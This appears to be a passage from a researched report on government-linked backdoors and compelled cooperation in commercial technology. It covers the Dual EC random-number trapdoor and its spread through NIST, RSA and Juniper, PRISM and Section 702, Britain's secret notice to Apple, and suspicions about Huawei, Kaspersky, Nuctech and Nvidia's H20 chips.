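The eavesdropper has to guess the 16 missing bits of the output, which leaves 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities. About half of these do not match any point on the curve. The eavesdropper uses each of the remaining 33,000 or so to calculate a possible next state, and checks which one predicts the generator's next few bytes. An ordinary computer can do this easily. If the generator had dropped 128 bits instead of 16, there would have been 2^128 possibilities, far too many to try.

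### What outsiders could prove

Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson made the attack widely known in August 2007 with a short talk at a conference in Santa Barbara, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They had replaced Q with a point of their own so that they knew the secret number. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state.

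This proved that the trapdoor was possible, and that the generator was secure only if nobody knew d for the official points. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, because they did not know how Q was chosen. They could not find out by examining the algorithm, because calculating d from P and Q means solving the discrete logarithm problem, and the output looks the same whether or not someone has d.

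Whether anyone knows d therefore depends on how Q was made. The simplest way is to pick a secret number and multiply P by it, and whoever does this can quickly calculate d. A designer who wants to be trusted can instead derive Q from a published string of text by a fixed procedure. Nobody then learns d, and anyone can repeat the procedure to check Q. NIST did not explain in its standard where the points came from.

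Emails made public in 2014 show that John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, had asked about this in October 2004. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that Q was essentially "the public key for some random private key". That private key would open the trapdoor. Johnson added that Q could be generated more safely, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood why this mattered.

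By the following year, the NSA knew that others had noticed the problem. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported the attack in 2005 to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which was preparing its own version of the standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had found the attack independently, and in January 2005 they applied for a patent that covered both using the trapdoor and avoiding it. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department for a secrecy review, and Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the trapdoor by April 2005 at the latest.

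All this makes it likely that somebody at the NSA could have calculated d, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for forbidding discussion of the safer method. None of this proves that the agency kept or used the number. The Globe and Mail's *The strange connection between the NSA and an Ontario tech firm* (2014) stated that leaked documents showed that the NSA held the secret keys. The New York Times, which had reported on the documents a year earlier, wrote more cautiously that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency had engineered the weakness.

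### From one draft to three standards

Most developers take their random number generators from published standards because they lack the time and expertise to evaluate the alternatives, so the NSA did not have to persuade each software company that Dual EC was a good design.

Dual EC entered three standards through much the same text. In 2003, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished draft without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that was based on the ANSI draft and included Dual EC. ISO published a standard that included Dual EC in 2005.

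NIST released its own draft in December 2005 and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment. In March 2006, after the deadline, the Norwegian mathematician Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was measurably biased. In May, two Dutch researchers improved on his result and said there was no reason to use the generator. NIST published the standard in June without correcting the bias.

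NIST named two of its own employees as the standard's authors and did not mention the NSA's role. One of them, Kelsey, had written on an internal draft that the mathematics of Dual EC was at "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "the NSA guys", among others. Outside reviewers who trusted NIST's judgment were therefore often trusting the NSA's without knowing it.

An appendix to the standard explained how users could generate their own P and Q, which would have protected anyone who did it properly, but recommended against doing so. A product that used Dual EC could be certified under FIPS 140-2, the federal security standard for encryption products, only if it used the official points, which came from the NSA. US government buyers require NIST's approval for many products, so a company that replaced those points risked losing federal sales.

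Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent account in 2014. He said that the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly, and was happy for others to use different points. The certification rule is hard to reconcile with his claim about different points. He was right about speed, though. Dual EC is thousands of times slower than the alternatives, so a company would need some other reason to adopt it.

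In November 2007 the security researcher Bruce Schneier publicized Shumow and Ferguson's finding in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* and advised readers never to use the algorithm. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence of anyone having the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC in the standard. But nobody outside the NSA could have obtained such evidence without a leak or a confession.

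Dozens of commercial encryption libraries included Dual EC, although academic cryptographers assumed it was dead. Scientific American lists Microsoft, Cisco, Symantec and RSA among the companies that supplied it. Customers probably never used some of these copies. The certified version of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on, which suggests that nobody used it there. The fault had also gone unnoticed during certification.

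### The 2013 disclosures and the RSA contract

In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The documents described the SIGINT Enabling Project, an NSA effort to influence commercial encryption products and standards. In its 2013 budget request, quoted by The n-Category Café (2014), a mathematics blog, the agency asked for money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". The documents also show that the NSA privately called its work on the international standard "a challenge in finesse". The documents are much better evidence of a general policy than of what happened at any particular company.

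Three months later, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters, in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in BSafe. BSafe was a toolkit that other software companies used to add encryption to their products. Few developers change a default, so a single contract could affect customers who had never heard of RSA or Dual EC. In the 1990s, RSA had led the industry's opposition to the Clipper chip, a government scheme to put a decryption key for officials into phones and computers.

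The sum was large for the part of RSA that received it. BSafe and related tools brought in $27.5 million in 2005, less than 9 percent of the company's revenue. Former employees said business managers handled the deal and nobody raised concerns, because most of the cryptographers who might have done so had left. Several of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed said government officials had misled RSA by presenting the formula as an advance in security.

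RSA adopted Dual EC before NIST approved it, which also helped the algorithm win approval. An official familiar with the proceedings told Menn that the NSA then cited the algorithm's early use inside the government to argue for approval.

Two days after the story appeared, RSA (2013) "categorically" denied making a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into BSafe. It said it had chosen Dual EC as the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and that customers could always choose another generator. It also said it had relied on NIST to judge the concerns researchers raised in 2007, and had never signed a contract with the intention of weakening its products.

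RSA did not say whether it had received $10 million. Its denial concerns what it knew and intended, so it is compatible with the employees' claim that the NSA had deceived the company. Menn gives no date for the contract but says the payment was more than a third of the division's revenue in the previous year. Ten million dollars is 36 percent of the 2005 figure, which suggests the contract dates from 2006, two years after RSA says it chose Dual EC. The money may therefore have rewarded or prolonged an existing decision. The contract has not been made public, and Menn's evidence for the payment is two unnamed sources.

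A group that included Bernstein tested what an eavesdropper who knew d could have done to BSafe. They did not have d, so they replaced the official points in several libraries with their own and attacked TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. On a cluster of 16 processors, recovering the generator's state took less than three seconds for the C version of BSafe and up to 64 minutes for the Java version. The Java version took longer because it revealed only 28 consecutive bytes of output, which left 32 bits to guess instead of 16.

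BSafe also offered an optional feature, Extended Random, that would have removed this difficulty by making each side of a connection send a longer nonce. An NSA employee co-wrote the technical proposal for it in 2008. According to the proposal, the US Defense Department had requested the feature and paid for the work to achieve "cryptographic parity" between the length of the nonce and the strength of the encryption. Bernstein and colleagues found no known attack on the shorter nonces that would justify the change. Few people used Extended Random, but it is a documented example of a defence buyer requesting a feature that happened to make Dual EC easier to exploit.

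### NIST withdraws the algorithm

Within days of the September 2013 reports, NIST's *Supplemental ITL Bulletin for September 2013* (2013) strongly recommended that nobody use Dual EC until the concerns had been resolved. It acknowledged that the standard had not described the origin of the points, and that the issue had come up during development. At the time, NIST had thought it sufficient to give users the option of generating different points. The bulletin did not mention that the certification rule had discouraged companies from doing so.

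In April 2014, NIST (2014) removed Dual EC from the draft of the revised standard, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence. It told federal agencies and other buyers to ask suppliers whether their products relied on the algorithm. Concerns about Dual EC had already led it to review how it develops standards. NIST published the final revision, without Dual EC, in 2015. It has always denied that it would knowingly weaken a standard, and the record suggests it trusted the NSA too much.

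In a 2015 article quoted in *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020), the NSA's research director called the agency's failure to drop support for Dual EC after 2007 "regrettable". The director was admitting a mistake in responding to the weakness, but not that anyone had created it on purpose.

### How Dual EC got into Juniper's firewalls

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls connect offices through virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links across the public internet. Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system, in October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's warning.

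Juniper told a security researcher in 2016 that Dual EC had been a "customer requirement", according to a Reuters report quoted in Schneier (2020), *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*. In 2020 it also told members of Congress that a customer had requested the algorithm. According to SecurityWeek, Juniper would not name the customer or say whether it was a US government agency, and said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

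The US Defense Department is an obvious candidate for Juniper's customer. It was requesting changes that favoured Dual EC elsewhere in the same year, and Schneier told The Globe and Mail that government contractors had been demanding the algorithm while cryptographers were advising against it. But Juniper has confirmed only that there was a customer, so this is an inference from what defence buyers wanted from others.

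After NIST's warning in 2013, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS was safe because it used its own Q instead of the official one and passed Dual EC's output through another generator, X9.31, so that an eavesdropper would never see the raw numbers. On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS that could let an attacker decrypt VPN connections.

Juniper gave few details, so outside researchers reverse-engineered the software. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues compared dozens of ScreenOS releases going back nearly a decade and found that neither assurance held up (*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, 2016, and a 2018 version, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*).

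The X9.31 generator never ran in the default configuration. The program was supposed to fill a 32-byte block of memory with X9.31 output, using a counter to track how many bytes it had written. But it first called a routine that temporarily stored fresh Dual EC output in the same block and set the same counter to 32. The program then treated the block as full and skipped X9.31, so the firewall used the raw Dual EC numbers.

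Other changes in the 2008 release made the numbers easier to exploit. Juniper's firewalls send nonces when setting up a VPN, and Juniper lengthened these from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes of an output to recover the state, so the old nonces would have blocked the attack. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes. ScreenOS also began generating nonces in advance, usually before the secret values for the same connection. This helped an eavesdropper, who can use a nonce to predict Dual EC's later outputs but not to recover earlier ones.

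To confirm the attack, the researchers bought a Juniper firewall and installed a Q for which they knew d. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one using only its own recorded traffic. However, attacking one older type of connection also required knowing or guessing a shared password.

As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all the changes in 2008, but their motives can't be known from the software alone. It is suspicious that one release contained so many changes that an attacker would want. However, several experienced researchers failed to spot the problem with the counter even though they knew the code probably contained a bug, and the laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed it too. Juniper's engineers could therefore easily have introduced the problem by accident.

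### How an intruder took over the trapdoor

By August 2012, someone had gained access to Juniper's source code and changed its Q. They also changed the expected answer in a self-test so that the new Q would pass. The decryption attack required no other changes to the code. From then on, using the trapdoor required knowing the d for the new Q, which the intruder presumably did, instead of the d for Juniper's original Q. Juniper distributed the altered software to customers in official releases for more than three years.

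Customers had no way to notice, because numbers generated with the new Q looked as random as those generated with the old one, and an eavesdropper could record traffic elsewhere on the network without contacting the firewall. The unauthorised code that Juniper found in 2015 also included a hidden password that gave administrator access, but an intruder had to log in to a device to use it.

The NSA calls a weakness NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", when it believes only the United States can exploit it. Dual EC seems to fit, because nobody can calculate the secret key d from the public points. But the Juniper intruder replaced the public point with one that matched a key of their own. Debates about such schemes had mostly concerned whether a government could keep its key secret, and this intruder did not need to steal one. ScreenOS already contained the many conspicuous code changes that an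 attacker would have had to make to get the same access to a product without Dual EC.

The US government was a Juniper customer, so an American-designed weakness may have exposed American officials' traffic. Nvidia has since made a similar argument against putting backdoors in its chips. Checkoway and colleagues showed that the intruder could have decrypted VPN traffic, but they had no evidence of what, if anything, the intruder read. No one has publicly proved who the intruder was, though Schneier describes them as an unnamed foreign adversary.

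It is less clear whether the NSA could ever use the trapdoor in ScreenOS. Juniper used its own Q and has not explained how it generated it. If its engineers chose the point honestly, the NSA gained nothing from ScreenOS, and the intruder was the first person who could use the trapdoor. If someone instead supplied Juniper with a Q whose d they knew, the intruder's change locked them out of every firewall that installed the new software. An intelligence agency that had been reading this traffic would presumably have noticed the loss years before Juniper's announcement, though no evidence has emerged that one did.

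Juniper's first fix, in December 2015, restored its original Q and left Dual EC in place. The company agreed to remove the algorithm only after the press reported the researchers' findings.

In early 2021, a group of members of Congress asked the NSA whether it had known of a backdoor when it submitted Dual EC to NIST, and whether it had really chosen Q in a "secure, classified way" (Rep. Lynch's office, *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*). Their letter also asked for a "lessons learned" report on the algorithm, which senior NSA officials had mentioned to Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018. Wyden's spokesman had said in 2020 that the NSA claimed it could not find the report (quoted by cyberwar.nl, 2020).

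## PRISM, Huawei, Kaspersky and Nuctech: secret legal orders and suspected suppliers

A state can also order a supplier to cooperate and forbid it to tell its customers. Court records and official admissions confirm that the United States has done this to its largest internet companies since 2007. Western officials suspect that China could use the telecoms firm Huawei and the scanner maker Nuctech in a similar way, and that Russia could use the antivirus company Kaspersky. The public evidence against these three companies is much weaker.

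### Section 702 and PRISM

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States without individual warrants. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence first send a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. The certification describes the kind of intelligence they want and the rules for choosing targets and handling the data. The court can approve it for up to a year but does not approve individual targets.

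The two officials then send each company a directive requiring it to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" and to protect the secrecy of the collection. NSA analysts choose the targets and identify each one by a selector, such as an email address. A company can challenge its directive in the same court, and the government can ask that court to enforce it.

The US government does not have to suspect a target of any crime, because foreign intelligence includes information about the conduct of American foreign affairs. A 2010 certification, which the Washington Post published in 2014, covered 193 countries. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 268,590 targets in 2023.

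PRISM is the part of this collection in which internet companies hand over their users' messages. In June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published NSA slides about it that Edward Snowden had leaked. The slides listed nine services and when each one joined, starting with Microsoft in September 2007, under a temporary law that preceded Section 702, and ending with Apple in October 2012. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of the companies. The companies denied giving the NSA such access, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US watchdog, supported their account in a 2014 report. According to the report, the FBI sends selectors, such as email addresses, to a company on the NSA's behalf, and the company must hand over the messages to and from them. In a 2011 opinion, since declassified, the surveillance court put collection under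 Section 702 at more than 250 million internet communications a year, about 91 percent of them from providers.

In 2007 Yahoo tried to refuse a directive under the temporary law by challenging it, and the government threatened the company with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost its appeal in 2008. The appeals court published its opinion in January 2009 without naming the company, and Yahoo's customers did not learn until 2013 that the case involved Yahoo.

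So both the leverage and its use are documented. The statute was public, but the companies' names and the scale of the collection were secret. This doesn't show that any company weakened a product under Section 702. In 2017 intelligence officials told Senator Ron Wyden that the government had so far not sought a court order under the section to make a provider alter its encryption.

In April 2024, Congress widened the group of companies that can receive directives. The law already covered telephone companies, email services, cloud operators and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that one company fell outside this definition, and the appeals court agreed. The New York Times reported that the company ran a data centre for cloud computing. Congress responded by removing the word "communication" and adding any service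 provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. It exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.

The change matters most for firms that rent out space and electricity for other companies' servers. These firms have no customer accounts to search, but their staff can reach the cables and machines. If a tenant has encrypted its disks and connections, the firm can deliver only scrambled data. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case, but this did not change the statute, and Congress left a proposed correction out of that year's final legislation.

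Judging by its wording, even the old definition probably covered an AI developer that answers prompts over the internet, because it included providers of remote computing. No published ruling has settled the point, and no public record shows that a developer has received a directive.

Section 702 has expired, but collection continues under existing court orders, which allow it until 17 March 2027. In April 2026 Congress extended the law for ten days after an overnight standoff (Guariglia 2026, *Keep Pushing*). Later that month the House voted to renew it until April 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The law lapsed that month amid a dispute over what a lapse would mean in practice (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*).

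In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal so that companies would not start refusing to comply. The government evidently expects some companies to cooperate only while the law clearly requires it.

A renewal with stricter rules might do little for foreign customers. The main dispute is over searches for information about Americans in the collected data, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). Critics also cite an unpublished ruling in which the surveillance court reportedly faulted agencies for running such searches through filtering tools without logging them (Homeland Security News Wire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*).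 Requiring a warrant for those searches would not stop the NSA from targeting a foreign ministry's email.

### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Britain used a secret order to change what Apple, an American company, offers there. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Officials still need a separate warrant to read anyone's messages. Companies are generally forbidden to confirm that they have received such a notice.

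The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud storage. Apple normally holds the keys to customers' backups and photos, so it can decrypt them when it receives a valid legal request. With the feature on, only the customer's devices hold the keys, so Apple can't decrypt the data. In February 2025, after the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice, Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users.

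The first notice seems to have applied well beyond Britain, because a court filing described a capability to obtain the data of iCloud customers anywhere in the world (Computer Weekly, *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*). The government reportedly withdrew that demand after American objections and issued another covering only British users. Apple challenged the new notice in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case against the government, learned of Apple's complaint from an order the tribunal sent it.

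For almost two years, ministers would neither confirm nor deny that a notice existed. In April 2025, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, refused to keep the whole case secret in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). But the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, still supported the ministers' silence the following February in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

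On 19 November 2026, the tribunal's judges confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The government had argued that even confirming the notice would damage national security. The judges inferred that the government had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice, so confirming it would tell hostile actors little new. They kept its contents secret and did not decide whether it was lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

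The notice's existence is therefore documented, but its terms are known only from press reports and court filings. Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key, and the government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help investigators. These statements can both be true, because Apple already holds the keys to ordinary iCloud accounts. British customers could see that the feature was gone, but Apple could not tell them whether an order was the reason. As of 21 November 2026, new users in Britain still could not turn it on, and existing users were waiting for a deadline to switch it off.

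### China's intelligence and flaw-reporting laws

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". They must also keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask for this help.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. In 2018 Huawei gave American regulators an opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets the agencies order an equipment maker to plant a backdoor. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly matters, because a Chinese company has no realistic way to refuse the security services or beat them in court. Clarke has the better argument about what China could do. But if he is right, the state could already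 compel companies before 2017, and Article 7, which applies equally to every Chinese company, adds little to the case against any particular one.

A more specific rule, in force since September 2021, requires companies that supply network products in China to report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rule also restricts publication before a fix is available, and bars anyone from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. Officials can therefore learn of a flaw while customers are still exposed to it. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traces how the ministry's reports reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

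The rule can be useful to an intelligence service even if the supplier plants nothing. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and it considered the rule a likely reason. Microsoft inferred this from the timing. Confirming it would require evidence that a company reported a particular flaw and that state hackers then used it before a fix was available.

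PRISM shows that knowing a government's legal powers can help in guessing what it does in secret, but can also mislead. Someone who read Section 702 in 2012 might have guessed correctly that Microsoft was receiving secret directives. They might also have guessed that the NSA could browse Microsoft's servers at will, which evidence published since then suggests was wrong.

### Huawei

Huawei says its employees own it. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about 1 percent of the holding company, and a trade union committee holds the rest. *Who Owns Huawei?* (Balding and Clarke, 2019) points out that employees have only "virtual" shares, which give them part of the profits but no ownership of the company. Chinese trade unions answer to a national federation under Communist Party control, so the paper concludes that if the committee works like an ordinary Chinese union, the state may effectively own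 Huawei.

Huawei replied that the union is only a legal vehicle, used because Chinese law limits the number of shareholders in such a company. It said that employees who hold shares elect a commission of representatives, which chooses the board. The union's formal shareholding is documented, but state control through it is inferred. A privately owned Chinese firm would also find it hard to refuse the security services, so the dispute over ownership matters less than it first appears.

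Britain examined Huawei's products directly at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre, but its staff held British security clearances, and from 2014 a board led by government officials supervised the work. The board's 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One mobile base station's software contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, the encryption library, including old versions with known flaws. Programmers had also used unsafe memory-copying functions hundreds of times, even though the same software included safe alternatives.

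The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The technical findings show poor engineering but do not support a claim of deliberate sabotage, though sabotage would be easy to hide in careless code. Anyone who found one of these flaws could have exploited it, including states with no connection to Huawei. In July 2020, Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions would force the company to change its chip suppliers, which would make its products harder to assess.

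In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and Huawei had helped to equip, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and Huawei denied it, and African Union officials said they had seen no evidence of spying. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found hidden backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy years earlier. Vodafone confirmed that there had been security problems, but said the supposed backdoor was Telnet, a common tool for managing equipment remotely, and could not be reached from the internet. Leaving Telnet enabled by mistake is a security weakness, but many manufacturers have done it.

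The most serious published claim is that a Huawei software update infected an Australian telecoms network in 2012. Bloomberg reported it in 2021, citing former national security officials. The code supposedly recorded communications and sent them to China, then deleted itself after a few days. The former officials said Chinese agents had worked through technicians who maintained the equipment, but they had no proof that Huawei's leaders knew. Huawei denied the story, and nobody has published the code. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had told its allies Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces built for police wiretaps. The United States published no technical proof.

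The United States ran the best-documented intelligence operation involving Huawei. Documents that Snowden leaked, which the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in 2014, show that the NSA broke into Huawei's network to look for links between the company and the Chinese military and to learn how to exploit the equipment Huawei sold to other countries. The operation has produced no public proof of such links.

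### Kaspersky

Antivirus software needs unusually broad access to a computer. It reads almost every file, sends suspicious ones to the manufacturer for analysis, and downloads new instructions several times a day. These features are normal in a good antivirus product, but they would also be useful for spying. Kaspersky is based in Moscow, and Russian law can require companies to assist the security services.

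In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky products within 90 days. It cited the software's access to the computers it ran on, Russian law, and ties between some of the company's officials and Russian intelligence. Congress then passed a wider federal ban. Kaspersky sued and lost, and in 2018 an appeals court accepted that the ban was a precaution rather than a punishment, so the government did not have to prove that the company had done anything wrong.

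That October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had stolen NSA files from a contractor's home computer after finding them through the Kaspersky software on it. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use the company's products to search for American secrets. Neither government has published the evidence.

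Kaspersky admitted that in 2014 its software detected NSA hacking tools on an American home computer and uploaded an archive containing the tools and classified documents. It said that its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered the copy deleted and that nobody passed it on. The upload shows how the software could collect secret files even if no one at Kaspersky intended to spy. The claim that Russian intelligence received the files, or searched for them with the company's help, is an official allegation that reached the public through unnamed sources.

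The United States went further in June 2024, when the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky software to new American customers from 20 July and updates for existing ones after 29 September. It reasoned that Russia could use the company to collect customers' data, install malicious software or withhold updates. The Treasury sanctioned twelve senior Kaspersky employees but not the company or its chief executive. Kaspersky objected that the ban was based on "theoretical concerns" and the political climate.

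The published case for the ban is mainly that Kaspersky has the capability to betray its customers. The evidence for this is strong, but it does not show that Kaspersky has ever done so.

### Nuctech

Nuctech makes scanners that airports, ports and border posts use to inspect luggage and cargo. Its state ownership is public. It belongs to the industrial group Tongfang, which is controlled by the China National Nuclear Corporation. The European Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* (2026) traces control of that corporation through a state asset commission to the Chinese government. The Star's *Chinese firm Nuctech, China business chamber criticize "unfair" EU foreign subsidy probes* (2025) quotes Nuctech as saying it has "always operated independently". Even if that is true, its owner could still intervene.

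The European Union is investigating Nuctech's prices, but the company is also suspected of espionage, according to *Raiduri UE, suspiciuni de spionaj și un ordin secret de la Beijing* (Stoian, 2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. In April 2024 the Commission searched Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands under its Foreign Subsidies Regulation. It opened an in-depth investigation in December 2025 because it saw signs that Chinese grants, tax breaks and cheap loans had helped Nuctech underbid competitors for public contracts. In its notice, the Commission does not allege that the scanners secretly collect data.

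The investigation did suggest that Nuctech's Chinese parent company controls some of the data from its European offices. The inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several employees in the Dutch and Polish offices. Nuctech refused access, saying the emails were on its parent company's servers in China, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court order highlights the European Commission's extensive dawn raid powers* (2024). It asked the EU courts to suspend the inspection, arguing that compliance would break Chinese law. The courts refused in August 2024 and March 2025, partly because Nuctech had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm.

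On 15 May 2026 the Chinese government barred all organisations and individuals from helping with the Commission's cross-border demands in the Nuctech case. It also cited data security rules that restrict the transfer of data stored in China to foreign authorities. The Commission defended its requests as standard practice in competition investigations (Swissinfo, *Bruselas defiende su investigación sobre la china Nuctech*). The EU's General Court had heard Nuctech's main challenge in April but had not ruled by mid-June, when the subsidy investigation was still open (Simmons & Simmons, *FSR and Nuctech*, 2026). In August China issued a similar order to protect the online retailer JD.com, and its commerce ministry again demanded that the EU change course (Xinhua, *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules*, 2026).

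China's leverage over what Nuctech discloses is documented, but China used it openly, to keep office emails from a European regulator. This does not show that anyone in China reads cargo images from European ports.

Other governments have restricted Nuctech for different reasons. Lithuania banned it in 2021 on national security grounds, according to Ratopati's *EU probes Chinese airport scanner firm over subsidies*. The United States put it on an export blacklist in December 2020, saying its lower-performing equipment hampered efforts to catch nuclear smugglers. A networked scanner could leak information such as what a port handles and which shipments officers inspect, but nobody has published technical evidence that a Nuctech machine has done so. The claim of secret data access is therefore an inference from the company's ownership, Chinese law and the data its machines can collect.

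### What source-code review can establish

Huawei and Kaspersky both tried to reassure customers by letting outsiders read their source code, the instructions programmers write to create a program. Huawei already had a British centre for this and opened another in Brussels in 2019. Kaspersky opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018 and moved the processing of European customers' data to Switzerland.

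Reviewers can find bad programming, as the British centre repeatedly did, and crude backdoors such as a fixed administrator password. Subtle backdoors are much harder to find, and reviewers may miss them, as they missed the fault in Juniper's firewalls.

The reviewers must also check that the code they read is the code customers run. They usually do this with a reproducible build, compiling the source code themselves and comparing the result, bit by bit, with the product on sale. Huawei's process for building software was so inconsistent that for years the British centre could not do this reliably, so the centre's engineers could not be sure that telephone networks were running the version they had studied. A match also verifies only the software, so this check would not detect a hidden function in a chip.

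An attacker may also change the software after the source code has passed review. Hackers whom the United States identified as Russian intelligence officers did this to SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, in an attack discovered in 2020. When the company's computers started compiling the product, the hackers' malware swapped in an altered source file and then restored the original, so an auditor who read only the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. Up to 18,000 customers installed the resulting update, which carried SolarWinds's genuine digital signature.

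Updates are the hardest problem, because a review covers only one version. A telephone company can delay a new release for its base stations until someone has examined it, but antivirus customers cannot wait that long because they need protection against attacks that began the same day. Kaspersky lets visitors to its centres examine past updates as well as source code, but a supplier could send a malicious update to a single customer without the reviewers ever seeing it.

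Kaspersky used this kind of remote control in September 2024, for reasons unrelated to spying. As the American ban on its updates approached, it removed its antivirus from many customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's product. It had emailed customers about the change, but some missed the email or didn't understand it, and were surprised to find an unfamiliar program running.

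## Nvidia's H20: location tracking, hidden trackers and the backdoor accusation

Western governments restricted Huawei and Kaspersky mainly because of what the companies could do, and published little proof that they had done it. China used similar reasoning against the American supplier Nvidia in July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require location checks on exported AI chips. By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law, and Nvidia had announced that some foreign customers would have to run Nvidia's location software.

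### From the Chip Security Act to the summons

The United States has barred Nvidia from selling its most powerful chips to China since 2022. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the typical smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Smugglers import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, then relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears, leaving investigators with nobody to question.

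Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who designed computer chips during his career as a physicist, planned a bill in 2025 to address chip smuggling, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. It would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips after their sale and rules for preventing chips from starting up if they are not properly licensed.

The bill that reached Congress in May was milder and left remote disabling for further study. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Commerce would also have a year to study other mechanisms, including ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and could then require the ones it chose.

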